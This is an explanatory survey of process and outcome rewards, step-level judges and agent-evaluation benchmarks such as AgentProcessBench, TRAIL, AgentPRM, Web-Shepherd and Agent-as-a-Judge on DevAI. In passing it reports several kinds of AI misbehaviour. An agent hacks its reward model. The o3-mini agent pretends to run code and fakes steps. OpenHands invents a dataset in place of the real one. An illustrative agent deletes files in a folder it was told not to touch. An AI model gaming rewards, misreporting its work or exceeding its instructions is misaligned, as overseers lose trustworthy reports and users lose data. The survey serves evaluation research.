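R1-Zero learned from solutions it generated during training, not from a fixed set of recordings. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that gather their own data in this way. They give an algorithm that, under certain conditions, learns efficiently from only the total reward for each attempt. They also construct a two-step problem, with $d$ parameters in the reward function, where a learner that sees only the total needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$, while one that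 sees each step's reward needs roughly $d^2$. Nobody has shown that maths problems resemble this example, but it disproves the general claim that step rewards never matter.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding progress, the change in the chance of success that Setlur and colleagues recommended, leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding the plain chance of success may change it. The plain chance of success can reward padding. If a solution has a 60% chance of success, an empty step that leaves it at 60% adds 0.6 to a sum of chances but nothing to a sum of progress. However, the proof assumes accurate estimates of progress, and training will push the model to exploit errors in those estimates.

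### Step-checking as a by-product

Training on outcomes may also teach a model to check steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on problem-solving does this implicitly. It uses ProcessBench to compare trained PRMs with models that never trained on step labels, including DeepSeek-R1. It also trains Qwen2.5-7B-Base on maths problems to see whether the model learns to check steps. The second experiment is the better test, because R1 differs from a 7-billion-parameter PRM in size and many other ways besides its reward.

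*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) applies the idea of rewarding only the final answer to the judge. Its method, TIPS, rewards only the judge's verdict on the whole solution, but GRPO gives the same credit to every token the judge writes. Training therefore makes written checks that lead to the right verdict more likely, along with their step labels.

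Training on just 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 63.8 to 77.7. A version already trained to reason at length rose from 60.3 to 85.2, well above the 78.3 of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM and close to o1-mini's 87.9. The gain depended on the written check. When the researchers had the first model output labels without reasoning, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

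The paper supports this with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \geq H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side measures how much information the written check $Z$ adds about the true step labels $Y$, beyond the model's first impression $R$. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the verdict $D$, the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate $P_e$, and any uncertainty about $D$ that would remain if every step label were known.

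Suppose a solution initially seems equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit of uncertainty), and the judge's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). In maths, the step labels almost determine whether the answer is right, so the last term is close to zero and the check must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. In an agent's task, even perfect step labels might leave a 20% chance of misjudging the outcome (0.72 bits). The bound is then below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that the check contains any information about the steps. The experiments fit this pattern, with gains of only 2.5 to 5.4 points on agents' runs.

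The bound is weaker than it looks, though, because detecting that some step is wrong already counts as information about the steps, even if the judge can't identify which one. Only the ProcessBench results show that the trained judge can locate the mistake, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed to learn this. Its final verdicts kept improving while its step-checking peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut.

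TIPS trains a better judge from outcomes, which weakens the case for collecting step labels. It does not weaken the case for checking steps, because a developer could use that judge to grade reasoning, and TIPS does not show that a solver trained on outcomes writes valid steps.

### Adding a process check to the reward

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checking the reasoning improves a solver. The paper addresses the "lucky guess", in which a wrong derivation gives the right answer. In one example, a solution finds the area of a circle with radius 2 by using the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and gets $4\pi$, which is also the area. Experts found that 17% of the responses to 2,500 science and maths questions were lucky guesses.

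PRIME is a benchmark for judges, with 2,530 solutions to university-level problems. Each solution has one expert label for the answer and another for the whole solution, which passes only if the derivation is sound and leads to the answer. To select difficult cases, the researchers ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge eight times on each solution and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. When the answer was correct but the derivation failed, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict 46% of the time, and four models built as verifiers did so 5% to 12% of the time.

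The researchers then used GPT-OSS-120B to train two base models for 300 steps. The reward was

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{derivation sound}],$$

and the comparison run used only the first factor. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, together with results for the untrained models and for a rule-based answer checker, Math-Verify.

| Reward used in training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
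|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 17.13% | 24.79% |
| Rule compares answers | 35.04% | 39.07% |
| LLM compares answers | 37.12% | 43.15% |
| LLM compares answers and checks derivation | 41.70% | 47.07% |

Checking the final answer with a simple rule accounts for about two-thirds of the larger model's total improvement and nearly three-quarters of the smaller one's, which supports DeepSeek's choice. Replacing the rule with an LLM that compares answers helps somewhat, partly because rules reject correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "4pi" for "$4\pi$". Adding the process check contributes another 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger.

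These gains are uneven. The process check raised the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.85% to 37.14%, but accuracy fell from 41.26% to 31.60% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. Four of the seven benchmarks are competition maths, so the average gives more weight to the kind of task where the check helped most.

The experiment also doesn't show why the check helped. The judge may have rejected wrong answers that the answer comparison accepted, in which case the gain came partly from better outcome labels. The check also means fewer solutions earn the reward, which alone changes what the model learns from each group. Wang and colleagues could have tested for this effect by withholding the reward at random from the same share of right answers as the check rejected. The benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't show whether the trained models made fewer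 lucky guesses.

One comparison between judges suggests that the derivation matters. CompassVerifier, a specialised model, judged answers on PRIME slightly more accurately than Qwen3-8B (88.7% to 87.8%) but whole solutions less accurately (73.3% to 77.3%). Both base models did worse when trained with CompassVerifier than with Qwen3-8B, with the smaller one averaging 34.2% against 37.2%. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison was not controlled and the two judges differ in many ways.

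PRIME's reward avoids most of what DeepSeek objected to. The judge gives one verdict on the whole derivation, so there is no need to divide it into steps, and the method needs no specially trained PRM. A model that fools the judge earns no reward unless its final answer is also correct, which would have blocked replies such as "Happy Birthday". However, PRIME is not evidence for scoring steps individually, since every token in a solution shares a single reward. Its 300 training steps are also a short test of whether a reward resists hacking, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

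### When the reasoning is the answer

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't work for proofs, because the problem states the conclusion in advance and a solution that reaches it may still be worthless. DeepSeek therefore returned to grading reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score, and its reward depends on how close that score is to the expert's.

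Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems reported in the verifier's critique are real and justify the score, and made the second model's rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from the same kind of checker, so the increase probably overstates the improvement.

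The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also graded its own work and received a higher reward when the grade was accurate, which encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before finishing. As its proofs improved and became harder to grade, the team used many repeated checks to label new ones and retrained the verifier on them. DeepSeek had wanted to avoid spending resources this way in January, but no simple rule could replace the verifier here. With a large amount of computing per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

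A second model that checks the verifier's output catches invented flaws more readily than missed ones, because when the verifier accepts a proof that skips a necessary argument, its output lists no problem for the second model to examine.

Machine-checked proofs remove this weakness by making a rule-based reward possible again. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and an ordinary program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups these checks with the results of running code, as rewards that don't need a person to judge each new attempt. The reward is still a single pass or fail at the end, like R1-Zero's, but a proof with invalid steps can't earn it, so there is little need to choose between rewarding the outcome and rewarding the process.

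The program can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows, and the program will accept a correct proof of a useless theorem. Someone still has to read the statement, although it is usually much shorter than the proof. Most other work has no formal statement. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks may have several good outcomes, whose quality depends on context or on consequences that appear only later.

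## AgentProcessBench and the grading of single actions

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) give irreversible side effects as a main reason to judge an agent's steps individually. An agent that emails the wrong customer or deletes the wrong folder may be unable to undo it, whereas a model that writes a wrong line in a proof can correct it without having changed anything outside the proof.

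Irreversible actions also limit best-of-N selection. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can't book a plane ticket eight times and keep the best booking if the airline gives no refunds. In that case, the judge has to compare the options before the agent pays.

Many other actions do no harm even when they lead nowhere. An agent on an unfamiliar website may click the wrong button and then press "back". *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such cases that actions are not clearly correct or incorrect. Some apparent detours are necessary, such as leaving a page to log in before commenting on it. There are often several good next actions too. For example, an agent searching for a camera can click on the search box first or type straight into it.

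### Four meanings of an action score

An action is correct if it is valid and does what the agent expected. It is useful if it makes success more likely, permitted if it breaks no rule, and efficient if no action using fewer resources would have done the same job. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete server logs more than 30 days old, but never to touch the audit folder.

| Action | Correct | Useful | Permitted | Efficient |
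|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tries to list the files with an invalid option, and the error message shows the valid ones | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Lists every file with its date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Opens twelve files to check dates that the list already showed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Deletes every file over 30 days old, including two in the audit folder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The fourth action scores three points out of four, more than the first or third, but it is the only one that does lasting damage. A PRM that measures only progress could give it the highest score, because it takes the agent from nothing deleted to nearly finished. This is a good reason to keep permission separate from the other scores. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly separates assessing how well a run progresses from checking whether it met its requirements.

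### What AgentProcessBench measures

AgentProcessBench combines these meanings in one label. A step gets +1 if it is right and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong, harmful or against policy. The fourth action above would get −1. The third is borderline, because Fan and colleagues treat acceptable exploration as 0 but redundant attempts that waste effort as −1.

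The 200 tasks come from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA has harder research questions, BFCL tests the use of software tools, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service under written policies. Five models attempted every task, which produced 1,000 trajectories and 8,509 steps to label.

Several rules deal with ambiguous steps. If an agent opens a valid link and the site returns an error, the step gets 0. Repeating a failed action unchanged usually gets −1 instead of 0. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Annotators must judge each step by the information available to the agent at the time.

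Two people labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three LLMs, which may have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. A judge that scores in the low eighties is therefore close to human agreement.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. In the table, a judge gets the first error right if it picks the same step as the annotators, or if neither finds an error in the run.

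| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

These scores look weaker against a simple baseline. Based on the published share of each label, a judge that marked every step +1 would get roughly 63% of the labels right, more than Llama did. On BFCL, where more of the steps are labelled +1, it would get about 77%, more than GPT-5.2 got with thinking (64.9%) or without (71.6%).

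The best open and closed judges both gave too many +1 labels, and both had most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often depends on whether the agent later uses the results. A judge that reads the whole trajectory can see this, but must ignore it under the rule against hindsight. The judges' accuracy at locating the first error also fell by 11 to 22 points in the longest quarter of the trajectories.

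The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of an agent's performance. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five agents, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

Step labels helped judges choose among eight finished runs on GAIA tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, in thinking mode, picked a successful run 56.6% of the time when it considered only the outcome, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels to choose among the runs it thought had succeeded. The percentages imply a set of 53 tasks, so the gain was four tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with one for Gemini 3 Flash.

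### Finding errors in long logs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave judges the harder job of finding the errors in an agent's raw log and classifying each by type. Its 148 logs come from a research agent working on GAIA and a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Each log consists of spans, which record single events such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators found 841 errors in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

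The error types range from invented facts and badly chosen tools to exceeded rate limits. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total, and many of these matter little. In one case, the coding agent tried to print the first 20 entries of a directory tree but printed its first 20 characters, one per line.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the research logs and 5.0% on the coding logs. Joint accuracy counts an answer only if both the place and the type of the error are right. The coding logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not take all of them as input.

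Newer models did no better when they read a whole log at once. Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, repeated the test in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 had a joint accuracy of 14.6% on the research logs and 1.4% on the coding logs. When their system had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added some checks of the whole run, joint accuracy rose to 61.6% and 63.8%.

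The improvement is probably real but smaller than this suggests, because the accuracy measure counts only the errors that a judge reports. An F1 score for error types, which also penalises missed errors, rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on the research logs and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the coding logs.

Some of the low scores may also come from judges miscopying the codes that identify spans, such as 9a55a664a0a9a9d8. About 29% of all spans contain an error, so naming spans at random should give the right place about 29% of the time. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0%, although both were fairly good at naming the types of error. A system that judges one span at a time does not have to copy a code, so it would avoid this problem.

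Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o, a much older model, only the name, status and attributes of each step in these logs. GPT-4o never picked the exact step marked in the annotations, while a baseline that always picked the middle step was right in 10% of the research logs and 3% of the coding logs.

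Repeated readings don't solve the problem either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a majority vote over 40 direct readings of each trajectory found the critical error only 29.56% of the time. Even a correctly located error may not have caused the failure. To find out, a developer would have to replay the run many times from each step, and *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that no realistic number of replays would be enough.

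### A PRM that guides the agent

AgentPRM scores actions while the agent is still working, when a mistake with the airline ticket can still be prevented; diagnosing a finished run comes too late for that. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, which reported an agent hacking its PRM, uses the same name for a different method. Xi and colleagues trained their AgentPRM in three simulated environments: WebShop, a shopping site with 1.18 million products; BabyAI, a world of rooms, keys and boxes; and TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items.

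Nobody labels the steps. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and the environment reports how each attempt ended. Math-Shepherd's method would also require many fresh continuations from every step, so Xi and colleagues used the PRM's own estimates to fill the gap. If $M_t$ is the PRM's current estimate of the chance of success after step $t$, the label for that step, leaving out discounting, is

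$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \geq 0} \lambda^k \,(M_{t+k} - M_{t+k-1}),$$

where the actual result replaces the last estimate and $\lambda$ is 0.95. Suppose the estimates after the first two steps are 0.4 and 0.3, and the third step completes the task. The second step's label is $0.4 - 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.965$. If the third step had failed, the label would be 0.015. Single labels therefore stay close to the run's result, and the PRM learns a step's chance of success by averaging over many runs.

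The PRM then trains to match both the label, which Xi and colleagues call promise, and the progress since the previous step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(M_t - \hat{Q}_t)^2 + \beta\,\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

During a task, the PRM guides a beam search. In the largest version, the search keeps eight partial runs, tries eight next actions from each, and keeps the eight most promising results. The table shows success rates for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B, except for BabyAI, where it shows the benchmark's own reward score.

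| What guides the search | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| PRM that scores promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The comparison puts the ORM at a disadvantage, because it was trained on finished runs and here has to rank unfinished ones. With a smaller agent on WebShop, searching more widely with the ORM lowered the success rate from 19.5% to 8.0%. But AgentPRM also did better than the ORM at choosing among finished runs, which is a fairer test. As a reward in reinforcement learning on BabyAI and TextCraft, AgentPRM led to steadier improvement than the other reward models. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses a simpler training reward, the average of several PRM scores for a step plus the reward for the final outcome.

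Beam search needs several copies of the environment so that the agent can try different actions from the same point, which is possible in a simulated shop but not on an airline's website. Web-Shepherd, Kim and colleagues' PRM, instead ranks five proposed actions before the agent carries out any of them.

### Grading whether the agent followed the procedure

An agent can also succeed while skipping steps that its users consider essential. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides checklists for 20 research tasks, with 133 yes-or-no questions in all. One task is to find how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a certain race. Its checklist covers whether the agent looked up the race results and whether it ran code to add up the points. An LLM judge reads the whole trajectory and answers each question, and the more important questions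 carry more weight.

On that task, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for compliance but gave a wrong answer because it made a mistake about the drivers. The GPT-4.1 agent gave the right answer but scored 84 because it added up the points itself instead of running code. The o3-mini agent scored 25 and also gave a wrong answer, after skipping the race calendar and pretending to run code.

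On the 15 tasks from GAIA, o3-mini solved six and GPT-4.1-mini solved five, but o3-mini scored 44 for compliance, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 70. Grading only the answers would have ranked o3-mini slightly higher, even though it skipped or faked steps more often.

GPT-4.1 matched human answers to the checklist questions 95.6% of the time on the GAIA tasks and 98.1% on five new ones. This is much better than any judge did on AgentProcessBench, probably because it is easier to say whether an agent opened a page than whether opening it was a good idea. The study is small, though, and someone who knows the task has to write each checklist.

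### Unusual routes

GPT-4.1 lost points for doing a simple sum of five racing drivers' scores without running code, although its answer was correct. Gritta and colleagues reply that the procedure required running code. That rule would be sensible for calculating a drug dose, but it is hard to see why it matters here. Scoring individual steps can penalize an agent for taking a different route that works just as well.

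The problem is worse when the score compares each action with an expert's. *PRO-CUA* (2026) notes that such rules typically reward an action only if it matches the expert's in type, target and text, so they may penalise valid alternatives. They also provide no useful signal once the agent has left the expert's path. *PRO-CUA* instead grades actions with a PRM, which also allows training on failed runs. Google advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, and to judge whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely.

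Dropping step scores does not always help, because the expected outcome can itself be too narrow. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an example from τ²-Bench, which reports only whether the whole task succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one.

A better reply is to score only constraints and milestones. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable route meets, and a milestone is a result that every successful route reaches. For the server logs, the constraint is that the audit folder stays unchanged, and the milestone is that the other old logs are deleted. An agent that writes a script gets the same score as one that deletes the files by hand, and an agent that deletes audit files fails. Anthropic's example of a refund agent includes such constraints. The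 agent must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100.

Web-Shepherd applies the idea to milestones. People demonstrated tasks on real websites, and GPT-4o turned each demonstration into a short checklist that leaves the exact steps open, so that applying filter A and then filter B becomes just "filtering". The training data also includes 40,000 pairs of a demonstrated action and a rejected one. Kim and colleagues took the rejected actions from models' suggestions and used rules to remove those that might be valid alternatives. For a new task, Web-Shepherd writes its own checklist of $L$ items and scores each proposed action by

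$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{in progress})\big].$$

With one of four items certainly done, one in progress and two not started, the score is 0.375.

On 165 web tasks, Web-Shepherd raised the number solved by a GPT-4o-mini agent from 39 to 57, and by a GPT-4o agent from 52 to 65. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge and used a checklist, the agents solved 40 and 44, so a weak judge made the stronger agent worse. Web-Shepherd also cost about a tenth as much to run as the GPT-4o-mini judge. Its gains are relative to agents with no judge, not agents with an ORM, and Kim and colleagues did not test it as a reward in training.

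Milestones can be wrong too. Web-Shepherd sometimes listed a filter that the website didn't have or gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the answer. Constraints protect only what someone thought to write down, but many of them can be checked without an LLM. A few lines of code can compare the audit folder before and after the run and detect the missing files even if they don't appear in the agent's log.

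## DevAI and the agent that inspects other agents' code

In October 2024, Zhuge and colleagues at Meta and the Saudi university KAUST introduced "Agent-as-a-Judge", a judge that inspects the files an agent leaves behind instead of relying only on the agent's log. They tested it on coding agents that ran on GPT-4o, so those agents' scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experiment still matters because later judges of code build on it and because people often cite some of its figures without context.

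### Fifty-five small projects

The team's benchmark, DevAI, has 55 tasks, each a small machine-learning project. One task is to build a system that forecasts sales at the Rossmann store chain. It has seven requirements, most of which depend on earlier ones.

| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| R0. Load the Rossmann sales data | None |
| R1. Split it into training and test sets | R0 |
| R2. Train a forecasting model and save it | R1 |
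| R3. Save a plot of the forecasts | R1, R2 |
| R4. Save a plot of predicted against actual sales | R1 to R3 |
| R5. Produce a web page with the results and plots | R1 to R4 |
| R6. Let users explore different forecast periods on the page | R5 |

The 55 tasks have 365 yes-or-no requirements in total. Vaguer goals, such as capturing seasonal trends, go into a separate list of 125 optional preferences. The team deliberately left out how well the finished models perform, so a project can meet all seven requirements above even if its forecasts are poor.

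Three open-source coding agents attempted every task, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Three human experts then checked the results and debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Experts' consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 22.13% | 44.80% | 42.89% |
| Requirements met, counting dependencies | 6.55% | 28.96% | 28.68% |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

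In the second row, a requirement earns no credit if the agent failed another requirement that it depends on. For example, a forecast plot doesn't count if it was made without the right data. Counting only completed tasks would have shown almost no difference between the agents.

### One requirement, five modules

The judge takes one requirement at a time. For R4, the plot of predicted against actual sales, it would work like this:

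1. The graph module maps the project's files and how they depend on one another.
2. The locate module gives an LLM this map and the requirement, and the LLM returns up to five file paths. Here they might be the plot and the script that draws it.
3. The read module opens those files. It handles 33 formats, including images, so the judge can examine the plot itself and not just confirm that a file with the right name exists.
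4. The retrieve module, which needs the trajectory, finds the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved those files, and extracts any errors or warnings.
5. The ask module gives an LLM the requirement and the collected evidence. The LLM answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" and cites the evidence for its answer.

The judge chooses which files to open, but its modules run in a fixed order and none of them executes the project's code. If the script drew both curves from invented numbers, the judge could discover this only by reading the script. In the bug fix with the skipped test, the judge could find the skip instruction but could not run the parser on 29 February.

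### Agreement with the experts

Zhuge and colleagues compared this judge with an LLM judge that had no modules to select what it read. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' consensus. The first row gives the agreement a judge would reach by rejecting every requirement, calculated from the share of requirements met.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |
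| LLM judge, no trajectory | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| LLM judge, with trajectory | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Agent judge, no trajectory | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |

When the judges evaluated OpenHands without its trajectory, the agent judge scored 30 points higher than the LLM judge, which did only three points better than rejecting every requirement would have. On MetaGPT, which failed most requirements, the agent judge led by only about four points.

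The LLM judge's low pass rate helps explain the gap. It passed 11.47% of OpenHands' requirements, while the experts passed 42.89% and the agent judge 42.62%. Together with the agreement rates, these figures determine each judge's precision and recall.

| OpenHands, no trajectory | LLM judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (met requirements that the judge passed) | 17% | 89% |
| Precision (passed requirements that were met) | 64% | 89% |
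| F1, counting met requirements | 0.27 | 0.89 |

So the LLM judge mostly erred by rejecting finished work. The same calculation for MetaGPT gives F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.76, a clearer difference than in the agreement rates.

The LLM judge did worse on MetaGPT when it was given the trajectory. It marked more requirements as met, and its agreement fell below that of a judge that rejects everything. The agent judge, which extracts only the relevant steps from the trajectory, did better with it.

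Later accounts sometimes confuse pass rates with agreement. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, reports that the agent judge differed from the human majority 0.3% of the time and the LLM judge 31%. Those figures are the gaps between the judges' overall pass rates and the experts' on OpenHands. On individual requirements, the agent judge disagreed with the experts' consensus 9.6% of the time and the LLM judge 39.6%. The agent judge wrongly passed about as many requirements as it wrongly failed, so its errors almost cancelled out in the total. An accurate total is good enough for ranking coding agents, but an agent that uses the verdicts to fix its work needs each one to be right.

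Errors also add up over a whole task. Tasks have 6.6 requirements on average, so a judge that is right on 90% of requirements would get every verdict right on only about half of tasks, if its errors were independent. When given trajectories, the agent judge credited GPT-Pilot with three completed tasks and OpenHands with two, while the experts found that each had completed one.

### What each module added

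To see which modules mattered, Zhuge and colleagues added them one at a time and measured agreement on OpenHands.

| Modules | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ask | 65.03% |
| Ask, graph | 75.95% |
| Ask, graph, read | 82.24% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate | 90.44% |
| Ask, graph, read, locate, retrieve | 90.16% |

The locate module raised agreement by eight points by narrowing what the judge reads. Adding a search module, which supplied the three code snippets that best matched the requirement, lowered agreement from 90.44% to 86.06%. The team first suspected that the search was imprecise, but a better search method raised agreement only to 87.70%. The projects had just a few hundred lines of code, so there was little to search.

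The team also dropped two modules that would have made the judge more autonomous. A planning module let the judge choose its next action, but the plans were unstable, so the evidence it collected could be inconsistent, and agreement fell to 88.52%. A memory module gave the judge its earlier verdicts, which the team expected to help because the requirements build on one another. But one wrong verdict could lead to others, and the team suspected that passing one requirement made the judge too willing to pass the next. With this module, agreement was 87.97%.

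These last differences are small. With planning, the agent judge got about six fewer of the 365 verdicts right, which is weak evidence against planning in general, especially with newer models. The team also chose the modules using the same OpenHands verdicts it reported as results, so the 90% figures may be slightly too high. The results without trajectories for MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot (88.52% and 83.88%) are a fairer test of the design.

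The retrieve module did not help on OpenHands but raised agreement on GPT-Pilot from 83.88% to 86.61%. Removing the beginning of GPT-Pilot's long logs made no difference. Removing the end lowered agreement to 82.51%, worse than having no log at all, because the last steps contain the most information about the project's final state.

The choice of model mattered less than the modules. In the version published in 2025, Zhuge and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three other models. Agreement ranged from 87.76% with Llama 3.2 to 92.95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lowest figure was 17 points above the LLM judge's best result on OpenHands.

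The 2025 version also analyses 36 of the judge's errors, half of which concerned datasets or data processing. In one case, OpenHands made up a dataset in place of a well-known collection of news articles. According to the paper, the judge checked the file's path and contents and accepted it as genuine, while the experts spotted the substitution. (The paper's table of examples reverses the two verdicts.) A few lines of code comparing the file with the original dataset would have shown that it was fake. In another case, the task required the agent to tune the model's learning rate and batch size, and the judge passed code that set them without any tuning.

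### What the 97% saving leaves out

The paper reports that the agent judge saves about 97% of the cost and time of evaluation compared with the three experts, who spent 58 hours checking the projects and another 28.5 debating them. The cost comparison assumes a wage of $15 an hour.

| Judge | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,297.50 | 86.5 hours |
| Agent judge | $30.58 | 118 minutes |
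| LLM judge | $29.63 | 11 minutes |

The wage is low for an AI expert, so the saving could be larger. But a developer without an agent judge would rarely pay three experts to check everything and then debate it. One expert took about 19 hours to do the first round, which would cost $290 at the same wage. The agent judge costs 89% less than that.

An LLM judge is the more realistic alternative. The agent judge cost only 95 cents more than the LLM judge but took about eleven times as long. Zhuge and colleagues explain that the LLM judge was expensive because it couldn't select what to read. An LLM judge given only a few well-chosen files would cost less, so the near-equal price is specific to this comparison.

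Two hours hardly matter for a benchmark that runs overnight, but they matter more if the judge supplies rewards during training or a coding agent has to wait for its feedback. Dropping the memory module helps because the judge could then check many requirements at once, instead of waiting for one verdict before starting on the next. The money matters less in either case, since running the three coding agents on all 55 tasks cost about $632 and either judge added only about 5%.

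### Three experts and their own consensus

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that the agent judge is as reliable as their human experts and may be more useful than an average expert working alone. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the experts' verdicts before the debate.

| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judge, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
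| Expert 38bb | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Expert 231a | 92.07% | 87.43% | 89.07% |
| Expert cn9o | 83.33% | 76.23% | 78.15% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

The judge beat the experts' average on all three coding agents, but largely because cn9o's low scores pulled that average down. It beat all three experts only on OpenHands, where it led the best of them by a single verdict. Without trajectories, it fell slightly below the average on MetaGPT and GPT-Pilot. The experts' majority vote beat the judge every time, by three to seven points.

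The comparison also favours the humans over the judge, because the consensus they were scored against came from the same three people. Where all three had agreed from the start, the team took their verdict as correct, so none of them could be marked wrong. The judge's scores are therefore more impressive than they look.

More seriously, all three experts were authors of the paper, and two of them did not run the code. One noted that there was "no need to run the code", and another described "just eyeballing the code for correctness". Expert 38bb's criteria required code to execute, and this expert agreed with the consensus most often. The judge didn't run the code either, so it and most of the experts could miss a bug that appears only when the program runs, and their matching verdicts would still count as agreement.

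For the 2025 version, the team paid ten students with no direct connection to the work to check seven of OpenHands' projects. The students' majority vote matched the consensus on 40 of 42 requirements, one more than the original experts' majority vote did. This suggests that the consensus didn't just reflect the team's own views. However, 42 requirements are too few to show whether the judge is better or worse than a single expert.

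### Judges that run the code

DevAI has become easier for newer agents. Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 73.0% on it. Their own benchmark, PRDBench, has 50 Python projects and 1,258 criteria, and its judge runs the code. (Shi, Wang and colleagues test agent judges outside coding in *AJ-Bench*.)

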